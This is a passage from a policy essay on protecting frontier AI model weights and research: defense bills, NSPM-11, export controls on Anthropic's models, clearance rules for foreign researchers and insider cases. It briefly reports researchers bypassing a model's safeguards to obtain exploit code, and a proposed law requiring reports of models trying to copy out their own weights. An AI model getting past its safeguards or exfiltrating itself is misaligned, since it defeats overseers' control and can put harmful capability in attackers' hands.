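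The next defense act could add a deadline or settle which copies the rules cover. A May 2026 subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would instead create a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department and a framework for deploying new models there quickly. The committee's summary of these sections does not mention security standards for a lab's own weights.

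A Senate vote to move toward debating the bill failed on July 14, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's version was still the Armed Services Committee's bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators had to reconcile the two versions.

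Other parts of the bills could affect whether labs want defense work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to provisions in both versions that would presume the government has broad rights to use whatever a contractor delivers. A lab might refuse to deliver its weights on those terms. If it gave up Pentagon work altogether, Section 1513 would no longer apply to it.

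Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, and the Pentagon would have seven days to notify Congress. The companies would also have to report attempted thefts, serious weaknesses, and cases in which a model tried to copy out its own weights. The reporting requirement would apply to models that a contractor develops or trains, apparently including those it doesn't sell to the Pentagon. That would fill part of the gap in Section 1513, but reporting a theft would not recover the stolen weights.

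### NSPM-11 and help for willing labs

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Section 4(c) gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats and staging joint attacks to test defenses
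- help with vetting personnel
- research on security that companies can't do alone
- better physical and network security for data centers
- technical support like the support that defense contractors receive.

The help with vetting could matter most, because a lab can't normally sponsor an employee for a clearance just to work on commercial model weights. NSPM-11 doesn't specify what that help would be. The government could easily advise labs on designing interviews, but searching its records on their employees would raise questions about legal authority and privacy, and the memorandum can't override existing law. The form of the technical support is easier to predict, because the NSA already offers defense contractors free security services.

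Section 4(c) does not require a company to have a government contract. The memorandum also bars suppliers from being able to disable military AI. Companies that repeatedly break such policies must be dropped, but the memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. A lab that had lost its Pentagon work could therefore still be a security partner, if both sides were willing.

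The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Agencies do not have to announce the partnerships or name the companies, so a lack of announcements would not prove that they missed the deadline. A strategy setting baseline security practices for AI in national security agencies was due the same day. White House officials and others must review the strategy before it is published, and NSPM-11 sets no publication date.

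Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the partnerships as voluntary, so a lab can accept the threat intelligence without isolating its network. The labs that most need help may also be the least willing to let the government examine them.

### Powers that do not depend on a contract

The government already has some power over secrets that private companies create for themselves, most directly through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to certain foreign nationals. The department can do this through a public rule or a letter to a single company. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump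 administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Export controls mainly determine who may receive a technology. A lab that kept its weights in the United States and gave only Americans access would need no license, even if it guarded the weights badly. The department can attach security conditions to a license, but those conditions wouldn't apply to a company that doesn't need one.

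The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further, defining "Restricted Data" as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition applies no matter who created the data, so people often call such data "born secret". In 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of a uranium enrichment method that the Australian company Silex had developed privately.

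This law might apply to a model that could reproduce detailed nuclear weapon designs. It wouldn't cover most weights or training methods, because they have nothing to do with nuclear technology. Congress could create a similar category for AI, as Arnold's plan would require, but drawing the boundary would be difficult because a method that makes a frontier model train faster may also help a university train a small translation model.

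The First Amendment could also limit such a law. In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the restriction was constitutional. A law that stopped researchers from describing their own algorithms might raise that question again.

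The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions of any kind, but normally only once someone applies for a patent. If a defense agency concludes that publishing the application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Inventors can seek compensation. A lab can avoid such orders by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, and it may prefer secrecy anyway because patents become public.

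A new statute could instead require security directly, as a condition of training or running certain models. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where federal rules require every licensed plant, including those run by private companies, to screen workers before giving them unescorted access. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for the changes to employment law that screening AI staff might require. A license could also outlast any contract and apply equally to labs that never sold anything to the Pentagon.

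Congress has considered milder oversight. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, provides for licensed organizations to audit frontier developers. An audit could reveal poor security, but the final law would determine what a lab had to do about the findings.

### Would security slow research too much?

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would greatly slow research, including AI safety research. Aschenbrenner accepts that there would be some delay but thinks the security is worth it. A single lab might not want to work 10 percent more slowly than its competitors, but he argues that the United States would be better off if every lab did, because slightly slower progress is worth more to the country than faster progress that rivals immediately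 steal.

Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that everything leaks without the new security and nothing leaks with it. To see how much the result depends on this, suppose a lab makes 100 units of progress at full speed, and its advantage is the progress rivals don't steal. The first row uses his assumptions, and the others use invented ones.

| Slowdown | Leaked without security | Leaked with security | Advantage without | Advantage with |
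|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90 |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 70 | 72 |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 50 | 49 |

In the third row, the security measures prevent two-fifths of the leaks but still leave the lab slightly worse off. Nobody outside the labs and intelligence agencies has good figures for any of these columns, and people inside may not either. The calculation also leaves out the danger of a hostile state or terrorist group getting the model, which could justify the delay even when the lab's advantage shrinks.

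Nevo also says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest SL5 rules would affect only small groups, because most work at a lab doesn't require reading the full weights of a frontier model. This argument is persuasive for weights but weaker for know-how, which researchers use every day and often develop by talking to each other. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, warned in the same article that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to a secure site in rural North Dakota. If the same rules applied to every frontier lab, engineers would have less reason to move to a rival lab, but some would leave the field or the country.

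Nevo's program avoids most of this delay at first, because developing security tools does not require anyone to use them. The delay would come later, when a lab had to move its research onto an isolated network.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Arnold has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but still favors state secrecy for the most dangerous models. If a lab's methods became classified, an employee who thought a model was unsafe would risk prosecution by explaining why in public. Outside scientists without clearances could not check the lab's reasoning. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but an outsider who can't see the information has trouble showing that officials broke this rule.

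The objection is much weaker against rules that protect only the weights. A lab can keep its weights on a locked system and still let outsiders test the model and publish the results. A safety researcher may sometimes need to study the weights directly, but could do so on the lab's premises. The risk to scrutiny grows when a lab stops offering a model to the public, as the draft SL5 standard expects for the most sensitive models, because outsiders might not know what the model can do.

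Contractor rules can also keep the public from knowing how well a company protects itself. If the Pentagon treated labs' security assessment results as CUI, as it does combined CMMC scores, the public would have to rely on Congress or cleared auditors to notice a bad result. Gillibrand's bill at least requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about thefts.

### Box-ticking and the small number of labs

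Defense contractors have often complied with security rules only on paper, as DCSA's field staff and the MORSECORP case showed. An AI lab could likewise write an excellent policy on access to model weights while its engineers bypassed it through an old debugging account.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that a Pentagon committee on AGI, which the same defense act created, could also become a "box-checking exercise". The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

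A strong point of Nevo's and Aschenbrenner's proposals is that they test security with realistic attacks. These tests are harder to pass with paperwork, because the attackers either reach the weights or they don't. A failed attack shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods and time it had, but that is better evidence than a lab's description of its own controls.

Such tests would be far more practical for frontier labs than for the defense industry because there are so few labs. If ten labs each received a ten-person team for three months a year, the government would need the equivalent of 25 full-time examiners. Money should not be a serious obstacle for the largest labs either. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February.

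But the most skilled attackers are scarce, and quarterly tests at ten labs would mean 40 operations a year. Based on RAND's estimates of what a top cyber power can manage, the government could run regular tests at the SL4 level, but not full SL5 tests of every lab each quarter. The agencies would also have to take these attackers away from other work.

The rules would also reach more than ten companies. Section 1513 applies to firms that store, host or deploy the Pentagon's AI. A lab's cloud providers and contractors may have their own access to its models, as in the reported Mythos Preview breach.

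Covering only a few labs would not shorten the rulemaking. Much of CMMC's delay came from writing regulations and answering comments, not from the shortage of assessors, and amending DFARS for ten labs could involve the same steps. Adding terms to individual contracts would be faster, but each lab would have to agree to them.

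## Foreign-national researchers and clearance eligibility at AI labs

Aschenbrenner and Arnold both want researchers on the most sensitive AI work to hold a security clearance. Many of the people who now do that work are not US citizens and so could not get one. Labs also have to decide how much of their unclassified work foreign colleagues may see, and in June 2026 the government briefly made that decision for Anthropic.

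### Who can hold a clearance

Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on clearances, limits eligibility to US citizens. Green card holders do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. The order makes one exception for foreigners with special expertise, who can receive what the NISPOM calls a Limited Access Authorization. This lets a person see specified classified information for a particular contract when no suitable citizen is readily available, but it is not a clearance.

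The conditions are strict:

- The information can be no higher than Secret, and the government must have decided that it could release it to the person's own country.
- Investigators must be able to cover the last ten years of the person's life.
- The authorization does not cover intelligence information, nuclear weapons data or the codes and equipment that protect government communications.

A Canadian researcher with a rare skill might qualify for this exception, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because the United States does not normally share classified information with China. None of the 12 employees on the lab's Top Secret contract in the earlier example could use it.

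If Congress adopted Arnold's plan and made the riskiest models state secrets, the citizenship rule would apply to the lab's own research. A Chinese citizen working at the lab could lose access to a training method she had invented.

Naturalized citizens and dual citizens are eligible for clearances on the same terms as people born in the United States. Under SEAD 4, the guidelines that adjudicators apply, a second citizenship is not disqualifying unless it conflicts with US interests or the applicant tries to hide it. Failing to report a foreign passport, or to use a US passport when entering or leaving the country, can count against an applicant.

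Relatives abroad often matter more. The engineer in the earlier example was a citizen who had lived in the United States for 18 years, but an adjudicator could still have refused her because her parents lived in Shanghai. Investigators may also struggle to check records and references in a country that won't cooperate. A researcher from China who becomes a U.S. citizen can apply for a clearance but may not get one.

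Permanent residents normally wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and many have already spent years on a visa. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. That would let more researchers apply for clearances without changing how adjudicators judge applicants.

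### How many researchers the rule affects

The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it does not measure how many researchers are ineligible for clearances.

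The same essay cites newer figures from MacroPolo, a research program that tracked where AI researchers studied and worked. By its account, 38 percent of the researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had been undergraduates in China. Five years before, the share was 29 percent. The essay also says that US institutions employ 72 percent of the AI researchers who were educated in China.

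The essay's 38 percent may come from older or narrower data than it appears to, because MacroPolo's 2022 figures include the same percentage for a different group, top researchers working at US institutions. A Chinese degree also doesn't establish Chinese citizenship, and some of these researchers are now Americans.

Labs do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so this example uses an invented figure of 40 percent non-citizens, which the national estimates make plausible. If that share applied to the 300 people with access to the cluster in the earlier example, a clearance requirement would exclude 120 of them before any investigation began.

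### The June 2026 export letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted in News Times (2026), the letter required the company to get a license to export either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

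Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said that the government had given only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

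Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the other accounts give this sequence:

- On June 18, a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.
- On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.
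- On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained restricted.
- On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Its letter specifically included deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
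- On July 1, Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide. It had already begun restoring Mythos to approved US organizations.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. DW reports that the company also agreed to proactively detect and address security problems, among other commitments. No published explanation suggests that a foreign employee did anything wrong. The dispute was about what users could get the model to do, and foreign researchers lost access because the license requirement applied to all foreign persons.

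The order was probably narrower than Anthropic's announcement implied. Anthropic referred to "any foreign national", but the export rules' definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents. A French researcher with a green card would be a foreign national but not a foreign person under those rules.

The legal basis for the export controls was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. The law firm knew of no precedent for using them to restrict every foreign person. The government has lifted the controls on these two models, but it could try to impose similar ones on another lab's models.

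### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The deemed export rule, which brought Anthropic's staff into the dispute, is much older than frontier AI. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. If a company needs a license to send a chipmaking process to India, it also needs one to show the process to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas, until she gets a green card.

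Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model involves such a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three earlier advisory opinions in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The department could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology because it makes distillation possible.

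Whether a lab's own foreign-national staff receive technology under export rules depends on their work. An engineer who opens the weights file probably does. A license is required only if the technology is also subject to a control, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the Biden-era rule on weights. But a model's answers can also be controlled technology, so an employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might obtain some unintentionally.

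Companies in other industries handle deemed exports through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A Just Security article recommends adapting these plans for AI labs. A chipmaker can track access by logging who opened a file. An AI lab would also need to log its model's inputs and outputs, because the model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

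The essay borrows its approach to screening from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. Section 126.18 covers foreign companies that the United States has allowed to receive such technology. Under certain conditions, it lets a British company with American missile drawings, for example, share them with employees from other countries. The employees must hold a government clearance, or the company must have screened them for "substantive contacts" with countries to which the United States restricts arms exports.

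Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) lets foreign companies screen employees for substantive contacts with restricted countries. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing dealings with its agents or nationals, a home there, or income from it. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. The section would not excuse an American lab from getting a license for its own foreign staff, but the lab could ask about the same contacts in its vetting.

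Chinese nationals face tighter restrictions under all of these rules. The Commerce Department has license exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but no comparable one for China. A lab would have to apply separately for each Chinese employee, include a resume, and keep the person away from the controlled technology until the license was granted. For military technology under ITAR, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping them out of work such as some biological and nuclear tests, which are designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, while letting them use models for other research.

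The contacts test can count against researchers because of their family ties. Read strictly, "continuing contact" with nationals of China would include a weekly call to parents who are Chinese nationals. A lab that wanted to judge people by their conduct would have to distinguish family calls from, say, a paid role at a Chinese university.

### Vetting according to access

Just Security proposes stricter vetting for employees who could do more damage. The five sensitivity levels in the draft SL5 standard follow the same principle. The table applies the two proposals to three roles. The draft puts the weight custodian at Level 5, but placing the other two roles at Levels 1 and 3 is an inference.

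| Role | Access | Vetting | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter (Level 1) | Ordinary office systems | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | A confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks |
| Tester of unreleased models (Level 3) | Answers that may include controlled information | A review of substantive foreign contacts | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
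| Weight custodian (Level 5) | The raw weights | A detailed questionnaire, interviews, and a review of finances and foreign ties | Travel notices, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving |

The proposals would screen the recruiter differently. Thiergart and colleagues would have all staff complete the "Private SF-86", while under the Just Security proposal, checks of status and official lists would be enough for most employees. The lighter approach seems more sensible for a recruiter who can't access a model or its research, and it leaves the lab with less personal information to protect.

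Under the draft, a lab reviews each job's level every year and rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job. Someone can start work before vetting is complete if other safeguards limit the risk. Even an employee at Level 4 needs an escort in the rooms where the protected network operates.

A lab that does its own vetting can ask about an applicant's life in Chengdu but can't check the answers against American intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues give this as one reason for their two-person rule. Government help, which NSPM-11 offers to willing companies, could partly address this limitation. Officials could give the lab a recommendation without sharing the sensitive information behind it, but a rejected employee might then have no way to correct a mistake.

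Labs are also building their own counterintelligence teams. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has also recruited from American intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Former intelligence officers may know what to look for, but hiring them does not give a lab access to their old agencies' databases.

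### Limits in employment law

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports by outside firms. The act requires employers to tell applicants what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

The law requiring that applicants receive a copy of their background report protects them from secret and inaccurate reports, but it makes counterintelligence harder. If a report reveals that an investigator suspects a contact of working for a foreign state, giving the applicant a copy could alert that contact. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

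A lab that uses its own staff avoids many of these requirements, though California still gives applicants rights over public records an employer collects. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state procedures for a few defined AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

Federal anti-discrimination law limits what a lab can do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin. A rule against hiring people of Chinese descent would plainly violate it, and a citizenship rule can also be illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing, but generally not people on temporary work visas.

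Both laws have exceptions that help defense contractors more than AI labs. An employer may hire only citizens when a law, executive order or government contract requires it, as with jobs that need a clearance. A lab that chooses to let only citizens work with its commercial weights has no such requirement. Export controls may justify keeping someone on a visa away from a controlled file, but not rejecting all noncitizen applicants.

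In August 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs. SpaceX had cited export controls, but those rules treat both groups like citizens for access to controlled technology. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before a final ruling. A lab could still face private claims or a change in enforcement, so it has good reason to base its vetting on access and conduct, and to ask citizens in the same jobs the same questions.

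### Espionage and insider cases

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, and he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

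Prosecutors charged a Saudi former OpenAI engineer with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. They did not charge him with foreign espionage, and as of mid-October the government had not said whether he was acting for anyone else, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. No court has decided whether he is guilty. His lawyer looks forward to defending the case, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

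Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card, so deemed-export rules would not have restricted what OpenAI showed him. More thorough vetting might have raised questions about his part-time position at a venture capital fund focused on the Middle East, but such a job is not evidence of spying. OpenAI's staff found the recorder, and detecting such devices would work equally well against a citizen.

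In an earlier case, the Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees, one Saudi and one American, of helping Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015 to obtain private information about its critics. Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi, left the United States before he could be tried. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, the American, of acting as a Saudi agent and of other crimes.

The Google case that Aschenbrenner mentioned ended in a conviction in January 2026. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, had copied information about Google's AI chips and data centers into a notes application, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Tighter controls on copying could have made this harder regardless of his nationality.

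The table compares what two simple rules would have done in these cases and in the two leaks of classified information discussed earlier.

| Person | Status | Excluded by a citizens-only rule? | Restricted by deemed-export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan (accused) | Saudi citizen with a green card | Yes | No |
| Ding (convicted) | Chinese citizen | Yes | Only without a green card, and for controlled technology |
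| Alzabarah (accused) | Saudi citizen | Yes | Unlikely, since the data was about users |
| Abouammo (convicted) | US citizen | No | No |
| Snowden (leaked to journalists) | US citizen | No | No |
| Teixeira (convicted) | US citizen | No | No |

Six cases can't establish whether foreign employees are more likely to steal secrets, because that would require knowing how many people of each nationality had access and how many thefts went undetected. But the cases do show that a citizenship rule would miss some serious insiders. Foreign intelligence services also recruit people who already have access. The Department of Justice has alleged that two agents of China's Ministry of State Security looked for recruits in the US Navy, in part by contacting a Navy employee over social media.

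### Exclusion, vetting and nationality-blind controls

Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June 2026 executive order on AI, according to Just Security, which cites a report by The Information. The order left out the idea after companies objected. The case for exclusion is strongest for citizens of countries whose governments can threaten their families or compel them to cooperate. A loyal researcher could still give up secrets under that pressure, and an American lab may have no way to find out. If a single stolen model could do enormous damage, even a small reduction in risk might justify losing some good researchers.

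But excluding foreign researchers would also send know-how abroad. In 1950, the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missile program. If an AI lab dismissed its Chinese researchers, they would likewise keep their knowledge, and China already recruits foreign-trained scientists through programs such as Qiming.

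Graduated vetting would let most foreign-national researchers stay. Its main weakness is that it depends on predicting who will become a threat, which the government failed to do with Teixeira despite its access to criminal records and investigators. A lab would also need continuing checks.

Nationality-blind controls don't require that prediction, because they limit what anyone can do. Software that prevents copying, rate limits and two-person approval would restrict an American engineer, a Chinese engineer and a hacker using either one's account. These controls are the best option for protecting weights, because most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. If a lab let only 20 people make copies, the upper limit RAND suggested, it could vet those 20 closely without closing the other 280 jobs to foreigners.

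Technical controls protect know-how less well than they protect model weights, because researchers have to understand a training method to work on it. For know-how, the lab has to rely mostly on vetting and need-to-know rules, and it would have to apply them to its American researchers too.
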